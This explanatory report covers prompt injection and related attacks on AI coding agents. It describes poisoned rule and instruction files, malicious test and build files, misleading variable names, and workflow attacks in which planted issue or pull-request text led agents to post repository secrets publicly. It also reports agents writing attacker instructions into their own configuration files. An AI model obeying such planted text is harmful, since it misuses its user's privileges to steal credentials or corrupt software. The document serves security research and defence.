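# Security vulnerabilities of autonomous coding agents and prompt injection in deployed systems

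## How coding agents work and why text can redirect them

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. Developers use these agents to fix bugs, write tests, review proposed changes and sort incoming bug reports. While doing this work, an agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as bug reports, web pages, error logs and the documentation of other people's software. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. It usually just produces a bad answer in a plain chatbot, but a coding agent acts with its user's privileges, so an injection can make it alter a program, delete a file or steal a password.

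### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or start a program itself, so the software around it, called the harness, does those things. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent.

The harness first assembles an input for the model. In Codex, this input contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, standing instructions collected from several sources, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. Each message has a role label, and the labels from highest to lowest priority are system, developer, user and assistant. The standing instructions have the same label as the user's request, so anyone who can edit them has a good deal of influence over the agent.

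The model reads all this as one sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments into which software splits text, and produces more tokens. Its output is either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to perform an action such as reading a file or running a command. The harness checks the tool call against its permission rules, sometimes requires the user's approval, and carries it out. It then appends the result to the input and sends everything back to the model, which may make another tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

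In Codex, each new input normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so anything a tool returns, such as the text of a file, stays in the model's input until the harness condenses the conversation to save room. Codex also has a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, but it covers only the command-running tool that Codex itself supplies. Bolin points out that tools the user adds through a tool server (a separate program that offers an agent extra tools or data) must enforce their own limits.

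### One stream for instructions and data

In that growing input, the user's request and a paragraph from a stranger's web page have different labels and positions, but both reach the model as tokens in a single sequence. All the model does with that sequence is predict what comes next. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model has no separate underlying categories of data and instruction, and that "there is only ever 'next token'".

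The labels have some effect because developers train models to take them into account. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the models they examined inferred who was speaking mainly from how a text sounded, even when its label indicated a different speaker.

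Forbidding the agent to act on anything it reads would not help either, because a useful agent has to follow some instructions in other people's text. If a project's documentation says the tests need a certain package, the agent has to install it. If a bug report lists the steps to reproduce a bug, the agent has to follow them. It also has to refuse other instructions, and no delimiter in the text separates those from the ones it should follow.

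Databases once had a similar problem, and engineers solved it. Programmers used to build queries by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A visitor who typed fragments of SQL into a name field could change what the query did, an attack called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the query first, with a gap for the visitor's input, and supplying the input separately. The database then treats the input as a value and not a command, whatever it contains.

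Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, place both flaws in a longer line of cases where one channel carries control and data together. Their earliest example is the telephone network, which once sent its control tones over the voice channel, where callers could forge them. Buffer overflows (input that spills into the part of memory steering a program) and cross-site scripting (input that a browser runs as part of a web page) also belong to this line. Where engineers have brought such flaws under control, they did it by changing the system's structure rather than by getting better at recognizing malicious input. That remedy is hard to apply to prompt injection. A parser can tell an SQL command from a value, but English has no grammar that marks a sentence as an order from someone entitled to give it, so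 "Update the version number" reads the same in the user's request and in a stranger's comment.

It is still unclear whether this problem is permanent. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce the separation inside the model at all. The measurements they cite, by Zverev and colleagues, support the narrower claim that current models do not separate instructions from data well enough for practical use, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably fixes this. David C writes more cautiously that full mitigation "may never" come, and accepts that some techniques, such as marking outside content as data, make attacks harder. Developers can therefore reduce how often a model obeys planted text, but this is weaker than the assurance from a parameterised query, which holds for every input, including those nobody has tried.

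### From a translation trick to indirect injection

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the sentence to be translated contained an instruction to write something else. This happened even when the model was warned beforehand that the text might contain such instructions. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison gave the attack its common name, prompt injection, and compared it to SQL injection. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that companies were already building products by pasting customers' text beneath a prewritten prompt, just as careless programmers had once built SQL queries. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had already reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection", and a Twitter user wrote of a "prompt-injection attack" the same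 month.

Willison at first hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query, an interface with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader replied that one GPT-3 model already had two such slots and still followed instructions in the data slot. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to the post saying that this separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with the existing design of language models.

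People on Twitter found a recruitment company's GPT-3 bot and made it recite its own instructions and insult politicians. Within the week, Willison (2022) argued in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that anyone able to write a sentence could attempt the attack. He also argued that automated tests could never show that a defence was complete, and that each new version of a model might undo a defence that had worked on the last one.

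These early cases were direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker and types the instructions into the system. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in content that the system reads during its work. The user is then usually the victim, and the attacker may never use the system directly.

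Greshake and colleagues built mock assistants on OpenAI models and gave them tools for searching the web, opening pages, reading and sending email, and storing notes. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by letting it read web pages containing instructions invisible to human readers. The planted instructions steered the models. Bing Chat refused some instructions when a user typed them but followed them when they came from a web page, and in most cases their influence lasted for the rest of the conversation. In one mock application, an instruction written into the assistant's stored notes took effect again in a later session. The researchers showed that such attacks were possible but gave no success rates.

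Greshake and colleagues tested one programming tool, GitHub Copilot, with less impressive results. Copilot, which at that time suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed, picked up instructions from a comment in a software package, but the effect was very sensitive to context and much weaker inside larger applications. The 2023 result is weak evidence of how a modern coding agent would behave, because an agent finds and opens files by itself and then runs commands, while Copilot in that form could only make suggestions.

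Usage has still not fully settled. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, uses "agent hijacking" for indirect injection that causes an agent to take harmful actions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, count instructions in a project's rule files as direct injection because the harness inserts those files into every request. By the definition above, those instructions are indirect injection because the user did not type them. Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection in that a user persuades a model to break its own safety rules. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as chatbots saying embarrassing things.

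### Borrowed authority

Planted text does damage because the agent that reads it can do things the text's author cannot. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this arrangement its name in computer security, using what Hardy called a nearly true story from the timesharing company Tymshare. Administrators had given a compiler, a program that translates source code, permission to write in a protected folder so that it could keep usage statistics there. The folder also held the company's billing records. The compiler let each user name a file to receive debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler wrote over the records.

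The compiler had permission to change that file, although the user did not. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler running with both its own permissions and the user's, with no way to specify which it was using. He also observed that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler was given a new permission. The same thing happens when a developer connects an existing agent to a new tool or credential. A web page that was previously harmless can now do harm, even though the model and its instructions haven't changed.

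Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and did not have one. This fix is harder to apply to a coding agent, because the model combines text from all sources before it proposes an action. An ordinary harness receives a tool call without any record of whether the user's text or a stranger's led to it. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what it could do if confused.

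Willison offers a simpler test for data theft. An agent is vulnerable when it can access private data, reads untrusted content (text from someone other than its user or operator), and can communicate with the outside. An attacker can then place an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent send out the private data. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, which continue into 2026, outside communication is generally the easiest to remove without ruining the product.

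Blocking outbound communication is harder for coding agents, which download packages and publish code as part of their job. Even loading an image from an attacker's website is enough to send a few words there. The test also covers only data theft. An agent with no network connection can still delete a folder or write a flaw into a program that its user later releases.

### A bug report from a stranger

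Suppose a volunteer maintains a small public code library for handling calendar dates. A stranger opens an issue (a bug report or request on the code-hosting site) complaining that the library rejects 29 February. The stranger also includes a line asking any AI tool that reads the issue to reword the greeting in the project's README, its introductory page. The maintainer then asks a coding agent on a laptop to read the issue and fix the bug.

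| Step | Text that enters, and who wrote it | Privileges present | What could come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness assembles the first input | The maintainer's request and the project's own guidance | None in use yet | Little, if only trusted people can edit the guidance |
| The agent fetches the issue | The stranger's report: untrusted content enters here | A token for the code-hosting site, perhaps valid for private projects too | The direction of every later step |
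| The agent reads the code and runs the tests | Source files, test output and messages from packages by other authors | The maintainer's account on the laptop, with its files, saved passwords and network access | Private files and secrets, including ones unrelated to the library |
| The agent edits the code | Results of its own edits | Write access to the project | The library, and everyone who installs the next version |
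| The agent publishes the fix | Replies from the site | Permission to post in the maintainer's name | Private text, if the agent copies it into a public page |

If the agent rewords the greeting, the injection has worked, although it has harmed nobody. A request to look up a password would reach the model in the same way. The model might well refuse it, since a password has nothing to do with leap years, but only the model's judgement of the request would stop it. The example also meets all three of Willison's conditions: the laptop holds private data, the issue is untrusted, and the agent can both use the network and post in public.

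The maintainer may also not know that the extra line exists. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, explain that the hosting site GitHub hides some kinds of text when it displays a page, while most agents receive the full raw text. They also note that who is at risk depends on the document. Anyone with an account can write an issue, and the maintainers' agents read it, often with permission to change the project. A malicious README, which maintainers write, endangers visitors whose agents read it.

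### Injections, software flaws and accidents

Reports of agents doing damage often group together events with different causes. In the calendar example, the harness worked as its designers intended, and the planted sentence took effect by changing what the model did. An ordinary software flaw is a mistake in the harness, such as a file tool that reaches outside the project folder or an approval check that lets a dangerous command pass as a safe one. Lee and colleagues examined eight coding agents and found 15 security issues, which they attributed mainly to inadequate policies and programming mistakes. Without any user approval, they could exploit these issues to run any command in five of the agents and extract data from anywhere on the user's machine in four.

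Attacks often need both an injection that gets the model to request something and a flaw that lets the request through. The distinction still matters when reading a security notice, because the vendor can fix the flaw and announce that the attack no longer works while the model remains as susceptible to injection as before.

Agents can also cause damage without an attacker, for example by deleting a database they mistook for a test copy or by going further than the user wanted. In a 2026 Federal Register notice requesting information on agent security, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation distinguishes between such harm from uncompromised models, adversarial attacks, and vulnerabilities that agents share with other software. In an engineering post on its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic divides the causes further into overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and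 a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. The defences overlap because blocking the harmful action helps in all four cases, but the explanations differ, and accidents and misalignment belong to the study of reliability and alignment. Willison, writing in August 2026, also distinguishes accidental damage from injection and worries more about injection.

Some attacks fall between these classes. Later that month Willison described one in which malware started running on a machine where Claude Code was working. A reader objected that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had never followed an instruction planted by the website. Willison agreed and renamed it a "confused environment attack". It was not an accident either, because an attacker had caused the harm.

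## Instructions planted in repositories and agent configuration files

A repository holds a software project's code, tests, documentation and settings. In the calendar example the untrusted text came from an issue, but a developer who points an agent at somebody else's repository gives it hundreds of files written by other people. The harness loads a few of those files before the model starts, and the agent opens the others only if its task requires them. An attacker who can change an automatically loaded file can count on the change reaching the model, and the harness will present it as guidance to follow.

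### What loads automatically

The files that agents load automatically are mainly instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which give standing guidance on matters like how to run the tests or name a variable. Cursor users call them rule files. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 480 instruction files from 85 public repositories. These included 234 AGENTS.md files, 110 CLAUDE.md files and 96 Cursor rules, and most of the rest were for Google's Gemini and GitHub Copilot.

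*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cursor loaded a project's rule files automatically in version 1.7 and earlier. It also describes a flaw in the editor Windsurf that put a file's name into the model's input, so an attacker could hide an instruction in the name alone.

READMEs, source code, tests and build files normally enter the model's input only when the agent opens them. In one set of runs with Codex, Zhu and colleagues found that the agent read the file they had tampered with in 86.4% of cases when asked to set up the project, and in 72.3% when asked to run the tests.

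An instruction file also carries more authority than a README or a test file. In Codex, it has the same role label as the user's messages, whereas a README arrives as a tool result. People write a README to inform any reader, so an agent has to judge which parts matter for its task, but they write an instruction file for the agent to follow. A model trained to distrust web pages and tool results therefore has little reason to distrust a file that its harness presents as the project's rules.

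A malicious edit to such a file can also keep working until somebody notices and removes it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoRedClaw* that some agents reload these files in every session, and that the text can become part of the system prompt, which has the highest priority.

Repositories can also contain settings files, which the harness applies but which may never enter the model's context. CVE-2025-65099, an ordinary software flaw in Claude Code rather than a prompt injection, let a malicious project configuration file run code before the user saw the dialog for trusting the project.

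### AIShellJack: poisoned rule files in Cursor and Copilot

Developers often copy rule files from public collections, one of which had more than 33,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub in 2025. That year, the company Pillar Security described how attackers could plant malicious instructions in rule files. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Your AI, My Shell* that industry reports of such attacks mainly concerned agents writing malicious code into programs and relied on isolated examples inspected by hand. To measure how often the attack works, they built AIShellJack, a program that opens a project with a poisoned rule file in a coding editor, gives the editor a task and logs every command the editor runs.

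They took five rule files from the popular collection, covering TypeScript, JavaScript, Python and C++, and paired each with a real codebase. They inserted 314 different requests for harmful actions into these files, one per test. The requests came from an open-source library of Linux security tests and covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, such as searching for passwords, creating user accounts and sending data out. The researchers reworded any request that sounded openly hostile.

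In each test, the user asked the editor to refactor the code (tidy it without changing what it does) according to the rule file. The editors were Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102. Both ran with Claude Sonnet 4 and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Cursor also ran in its automatic mode, which picks the model. The researchers turned on automatic approval, so commands ran without confirmation. They ran each test once, with a three-minute limit.

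AIShellJack scored each test by comparing the commands the editor ran with the command requested in the planted text. It counted a success if at least a fifth of the expected command's parts appeared, or if any matching part went beyond routine preparation such as making a folder. Because this rule is lenient, two of the researchers checked a random sample of 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. They agreed with the program's scoring in 99.1% of cases and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action. If the same share applied to all the results, a reported success rate of 84% would mean that about 75% of attacks completed the whole action.

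In Cursor's automatic mode, the attack success rate (the share of tests in which the agent did what the attacker wanted) ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. The researchers compared the other combinations on the TypeScript project only:

| Editor and model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic mode | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
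| GitHub Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The paper's breakdown of outcomes gives 73.9% instead of 76.8% for Cursor with Gemini, a small inconsistency that does not affect the ranking. Copilot was more resistant than Cursor with either model, so resistance depended on the harness as well as the model. When Copilot with Gemini did not comply, it usually carried on with the refactoring and ran only harmless commands.

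In a smaller trial with 20 of the requests, the researchers changed what the user typed. The attack worked 15 times with the original wording and 18 or 19 times with each of four others, including some that did not mention the rule file. Changing the planted text had a much larger effect. Of four alternative versions, one worked 19 times out of 20, one 17 times, one once, and one never. A success rate measured with a single version of the planted text therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers wrote it.

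Liu and colleagues also asked whether blocking the agent's access to the terminal would stop the attack. They changed the planted text to make the agent write the harmful behaviour into the project's source code, and it did so in 277 of 314 tests. They inferred that a developer who later ran the program normally would set off the attack, but did not test this with developers.

These figures, from mid-2025 products and models, show that two leading editors often acted on a poisoned rule file when nobody was checking their commands. They do not estimate how often today's products would do so. The 2026 follow-up by the same researchers repeats the 41% to 84% range from the same editor versions and adds no measurements on newer models. In it, Liu and colleagues call the problem a fundamental architectural flaw. The lack of separation between instructions and data supports this view, although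 the gap between Cursor and Copilot with the same model suggests that a vendor can reduce the risk considerably without removing the flaw. Neither study measured how often a developer reading the approval prompts would have stopped the attack. The planted requests were also plain, and an attacker who adapted them to a particular product might succeed more often.

### AutoRedClaw: instruction files poisoned in advance

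More recent figures for instruction files come from AutoRedClaw, a system that uses a language model to write attack scenarios and build the files and mock websites they need. Li and colleagues designed it mainly for personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which keep instructions and memories between sessions, but also ran it on Codex and Claude Code. Their benchmark has 330 cases and separates three situations, which the calendar library can illustrate.

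In a standard injection, a stranger's issue contains an instruction, and the agent acts on it while fixing the bug. The effect ends with the session. In what Li and colleagues call an inject case, the issue gets the agent to write a malicious instruction into its own instruction file. Nothing else needs to happen in that session. A trigger case starts later, with the malicious instruction already in the file. The maintainer asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of recent changes, and the harness loads the file. The case tests whether the agent then takes the harmful action. The agent doesn't have to read an untrusted page during this session, because the harness supplies the instruction.

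| Situation | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard injection | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| Inject: the agent poisons its own AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| Trigger: the file is already poisoned | 63.3% | 13.3% |

The Codex results fit the idea that instruction files carry special authority, since the trigger cases succeeded almost three times as often as the standard ones, but the Claude Code results don't fit it. Each percentage comes from only 30 cases, so 13.3% and 16.7% represent four and five successes, which is no real difference. The three sets also contain different tasks and attacks, so the comparison is loose. A cleaner test would place the same instruction in an instruction file and in a web page and compare the results.

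The high inject rates may be the more worrying result for users because an attacker usually cannot directly edit a developer's AGENTS.md. A test that begins with a poisoned file skips that difficulty. In the inject cases, the agent made the edit itself after reading outside content, and Codex did so in 23 of 30 cases. Outside the laboratory, a planted AGENTS.md has turned up on a customer's machine.

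Li and colleagues kept a case only if the attack had already worked on a trial agent, OpenClaw running the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the benchmark's percentages do not estimate how often an arbitrary planted instruction would succeed. They did not adapt the attacks to Codex or Claude Code, and doing so could raise the rates. Claude Code also finished the user's legitimate task in only 36.7% of the trigger cases, compared with 76.7% for Codex, so some of its resistance may come from doing less of the work.

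The personal assistants in the study give further evidence that the harness matters. Li and colleagues poisoned five kinds of stored file, and AGENTS.md was the most effective in trigger cases, with an average success rate of 50.9% across five assistants. With the same three models, however, the rate was 85.6% on Nanobot and about 18% on SeClaw, which was designed with security in mind. SeClaw also completed fewer of its users' tasks.

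GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are no longer their developers' newest models, but they are much more advanced than those in the AIShellJack tests, so the weakness persisted through a generation of improvement. The study did not trace a single poisoned instruction from the outside page through the agent's own file to the eventual harm. It also did not examine whether such an instruction survives many sessions, during which a user might notice it or the agent might rewrite the file.

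### How the user's request changes the outcome

An attacker who cannot reach an instruction file can still tamper with a repository's ordinary files, but whether the attack works depends largely on what the user asks the agent to do. Zhu and colleagues tested this by varying the request while keeping the attack the same. They added code to 20 real Python, JavaScript, C and Java repositories that would send the contents of a system file to an outside server. They put the code in a build configuration file when the task was to set up the project, and in a test file when the task was to run the tests, fix a bug or add a feature.

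This differs from the attacks above because the planted material is code, not a sentence addressed to the model. A developer who ran the same tests by hand would also have triggered the attack. The experiment therefore measures whether an agent notices malicious code before running it, as a user who delegates the work might reasonably hope.

The main experiment had 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, in which the agent could take any action without asking permission. The researchers counted an attack as successful when a mock server received the data. They counted an alert when the agent explicitly warned about the planted code, reported it or refused to run it. They used GPT-4o to identify alerts from the session records, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human reviewers on a sample of 192 runs.

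The attack succeeded most often, in 45.5% of runs, when the agent was asked to run the tests. The agent raised an alert in only 9.4% of those runs. When the task was to set up the project, the attack succeeded in 24.9% of runs and the agent raised an alert in 34.9%. The success rate was 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug, with alerts in fewer than 2% of runs for each.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agent treats a file. In one repository, the agent read the build configuration while setting up the project, spotted a suspicious entry and warned the user. When asked to run the tests in the same repository, it treated the tampered test file as something it was supposed to execute, and ran it. The explanation is plausible, but the setup and testing cases differed in both the task and the file that held the malicious code, so the experiment cannot fully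 separate the two effects. The comparison between running tests and fixing bugs is cleaner because the malicious code was in a test file in both cases. An agent fixing one bug often runs only part of the test suite, and may never run the planted code.

The researchers repeated the experiment with other agents and models, without any added rules or skills (installable bundles of instructions). Each cell gives the attack success rate and then the alert rate:

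| Task | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the project | 29.6% / 30.9% | 23.8% / 36.2% | 12.2% / 21.8% | 7.6% / 20.1% |
| Run the tests | 44.7% / 8.2% | 41.9% / 10.6% | 13.1% / 2.5% | 12.2% / 11.5% |
| Fix a bug | 4.4% / 1.2% | 10.6% / 3.8% | 0.6% / 0.0% | 4.6% / 0.7% |
| Add a feature | 11.9% / 1.2% | 15.6% / 0.6% | 5.0% / 0.0% | 1.9% / 2.5% |

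Running the tests had the highest success rate in all four columns, although its lead over setting up the project was very small in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. OpenCode was much harder to exploit than Codex with the same model. These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the products, because an agent that gets little done also triggers few attacks. In these runs OpenCode completed 20.6% of its tasks and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 36.8%, while Claude Code is recorded as completing none out of 610, which looks like a fault in the test setup. The paper's measure of useful work is uncertain too, because elsewhere it gives a completion rate of 64.3% for Codex in the same condition.

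The user's wording had a smaller effect. Zhu and colleagues gathered real requests to coding agents from social media, sorted them by style and rewrote the tasks in three of those styles. In the main experiment, the attack succeeded in 25.8% of runs with a neutral request, 26.5% with a vague one full of typos, 21.1% with a vague, chatty one and 20.5% with a very terse one. After adjustment for the task and the rules in use, only the drop for terse requests was statistically significant.

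The paper offers two conflicting explanations for that drop. One is that a terse request makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly and discover the malicious file, and the other is that the agent does less. The second fits the data better. Alerts were slightly less common with terse requests (10.6% against 12.7%), and in one closely examined example the agent made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before reaching the planted code. The agent also completed fewer tasks, so writing shorter requests is a weak defence.

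Adding explicit security rules to the agent's guidance did not help much either. Compared with ordinary skills alone, the rules raised the alert rate from 10.1% to 14.8%, but the attack success rate fell only from 25.5% to 22.3%, which is within the margin of error. The agent often gave its warning after the code had already run. Asking a current agent to run an unfamiliar project's tests therefore means asking it to run a stranger's code, and the absence of a warning is not evidence that the code was safe. The experiment covered only data theft by a fairly conspicuous command, and did not test agents that ask before acting or run inside a restrictive sandbox.

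### Repositories with no obvious malicious instruction

A developer might inspect or scan a repository before running an agent on it. A quick look can miss hidden text in a README, but a thorough scanner can still find it. Two demonstrations from 2026 involve repositories where even a thorough inspection might find nothing wrong.

The first came from 0DIN, a security research team at Mozilla, and involved Claude Code. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories*, the repository held only ordinary setup notes, with no malicious instructions or code. When a user asked Claude Code to get the project running, the agent followed the notes. Harmful code came in from outside the repository during the setup, which ended with a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. Tom's Hardware's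 *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* describes three innocuous-looking levels of indirection and says that the attacker would gain control of the developer's account and access to its secrets, such as API keys.

eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) calls this prompt injection, but it lies near the edge of the term. The user had asked for the project to be set up, and following setup notes is how one does that. The attacker never had to override the user's request. A filter that looks for suspicious sentences has little to find in such a repository, so protection has to come from limits on what the agent may download and run. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible against a widely used product in mid-2026. A single demonstration can't show how often it would work, or whether other agents would behave in the same way.

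*NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no instructions and changes only the names of variables, functions and parameters in Python files. The new names don't affect how the program runs, but a model uses them as clues to what the programmer intended. If the names around unfinished code suggest that some data is already trusted, a model completing the code may leave out a safety check.

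The researchers collected 200 files from 31 popular GitHub projects and removed the lines that security scanners had flagged, leaving gaps for an agent to fill. They studied four weaknesses: running system commands built from unchecked input, cross-site scripting, outdated cryptography and unsafe loading of stored data. For each combination of agent and model, they discarded any file in which the agent produced the weakness even once in ten attempts with the original names. They then had an agent choose misleading names and kept the versions that led to the weakness in a trial run.

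With misleading names, six coding agents running the same mid-sized open model, Qwen-3.5-27B, introduced the intended weakness in 22.5% to 56.0% of attempts. Aider, an open-source agent, had the highest rate, while Claude Code had 25.0% and Codex 23.8%. Some of the effect came from changing the original names at all. Averaged over the six agents, random names led to the weakness in 11.8% of attempts and neutral names in 6.6%, compared with 31.1% for misleading names. Random names are a better baseline for the attack's effect than the original files, which had a rate of zero because the researchers selected files with no failures.

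Misleading names chosen with one model often worked on another. For the weakness involving system commands, they succeeded at least once in 171 of 261 pairings of different models, so an attacker would not need to know which model a victim uses. A sentence telling the agent to avoid security weaknesses lowered the average success rate only from 22.3% to 19.2% across 30 combinations of agent and model, and the rate rose in 15 of them.

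The main limitation in applying these results to current products is that Chang and colleagues tested none of the leading developers' strongest models. All ten they tested were small, cheap or open. Results for the commercial models varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini produced the weakness in 5.0% of attempts in OpenCode, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 33.3% in Claude Code. The task also favoured the attacker because the agent always had to write the lines where a weakness was likely. The experiment does not show how often misleading names would matter in a complete program or in a language other than Python.

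NameTrap falls outside the definition of prompt injection because the file contains no instruction, so even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent it. None of seven security analysers, three of them based on language models, reported the targeted weaknesses in the renamed files, because the weaknesses did not exist yet. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend scanning every change an agent writes before anyone adds it to the project. Their experiment supports this for the attacks they counted as successful, since in each one an ordinary scanner, Bandit or Semgrep, had flagged the weakness in the finished file. The experiment cannot show how often misleading names lead to mistakes that those scanners miss, because they would have counted any such mistake as a failed attack.

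## Agents that read issues and pull requests in automated workflows

A developer who points an agent at a repository can watch it work, but many projects also run agents unattended. The volunteer who maintains the calendar library might set up an agent to read each new issue, label it and post a first reply. The agent would then read the stranger's report about 29 February as soon as it was posted, even if the maintainer was away.

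### How a workflow starts and what it can reach

GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, runs jobs that a project defines in workflow files inside its repository. Each file lists the events that start a job, such as a new comment, a scheduled time or a pull request (a proposed set of changes to the code) (Microsoft, 2026). GitHub runs the job on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. Depending on the workflow, the runner may receive the repository's files, the text of the issue or pull request, a GitHub token for acting on the repository, and secrets such as cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for outside services.

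Anyone with an account can open an issue on a public project or propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository. GitHub has two safeguards for pull requests from forks. It can hold a job until a maintainer approves the run, and it normally withholds the project's secrets from the job. A project can give up the second safeguard by using the `pull_request_target` trigger. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) calls this the natural configuration for a project that wants fully automated review of outsiders' work. These safeguards don't cover jobs that start from a new issue, and several of the issue-triggered jobs described below had access to secrets.

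The main AI developers supply ready-made components, called actions, that run their agents inside a workflow. In September 2026 a GitHub search by Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. By default, the Anthropic and OpenAI actions do not run for users who lack write access to the repository, but a project can turn this check off, and has a reason to if it wants the agent to answer the public.

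Unlike an ordinary workflow script, an agent chooses its steps after reading the issue. It also normally needs a key for its model, so the job holds at least one secret worth stealing even if the project supplies no others. Approval prompts don't help when nobody is there to answer them. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent can be led to misuse its own permissions on a user's behalf, but here the user may be anyone with a GitHub account.

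### PromptPwnd

Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, published by the security company Aikido on 4 December 2025, describes vulnerable workflows in working projects that put the text of issues, pull requests or commit messages (the notes that accompany code changes) into an agent's prompt. These workflows also gave the agent a powerful token and let it run commands or edit issues. They used Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Codex or GitHub's AI Inference.

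Google's repository for Gemini CLI was the main example. A workflow there sent the title and body of each new issue to a Gemini model for sorting. It passed the text through environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. This precaution prevents a better-known attack, in which a stranger's words become part of a shell command, but the words still reach the model.

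The agent had a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token with write access. It could run only a few commands, mainly for viewing, editing and commenting on issues, but Aikido showed that a malicious issue could still make it copy secrets into the issue's text, where anyone could read them. Aikido ran the test in a private copy of the repository with test credentials. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

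Claude Code and Codex were exposed only where a project had weakened the default settings. A project had to change two settings to expose Codex, but only had to turn off the write-access check to expose Claude Code. Daelman reports that an attacker who could start a Claude Code workflow without this check could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token. This was true even when the workflow's author had kept the attacker's text out of the prompt, because Claude fetched the issue with its own tools.

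Aikido counted at least five Fortune 500 companies as affected. This is a count of companies exposed, whether or not anything was stolen, and Daelman says only some of the workflows had a confirmed path to exploitation.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published attacks on three agents that run on GitHub. He found two of the attacks with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan calls the method "Comment and Control", a play on the command-and-control servers that attackers use to direct malware, in an account reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). The attacks used GitHub itself both to deliver instructions to the agents and to retrieve the stolen data.

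| Product | Text that entered | Privilege present | Public channel that carried data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | An Anthropic key and a GitHub token | A comment on the pull request, and the job's log |
| Gemini CLI Action | The title of an issue and comments below it | A Gemini key | A comment on the issue |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden text in the body of an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | A file in a pull request |

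Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that looks for vulnerabilities in proposed changes, copied the title of the pull request directly into the model's prompt. Guan wrote a title that the model treated as instructions. The tool didn't limit which commands the model could run, and every command had access to the job's secrets. The model ran commands that revealed those secrets and included the output in its report as a security finding. The tool then posted the report as a comment, as it would any other review.

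The attacker needed no server, and a firewall that blocked unknown addresses would not have stopped the theft, because the tool was designed to post comments on GitHub. A project can therefore prevent the theft only by keeping either secrets or strangers' text away from the agent, which would remove one of Willison's other two conditions.

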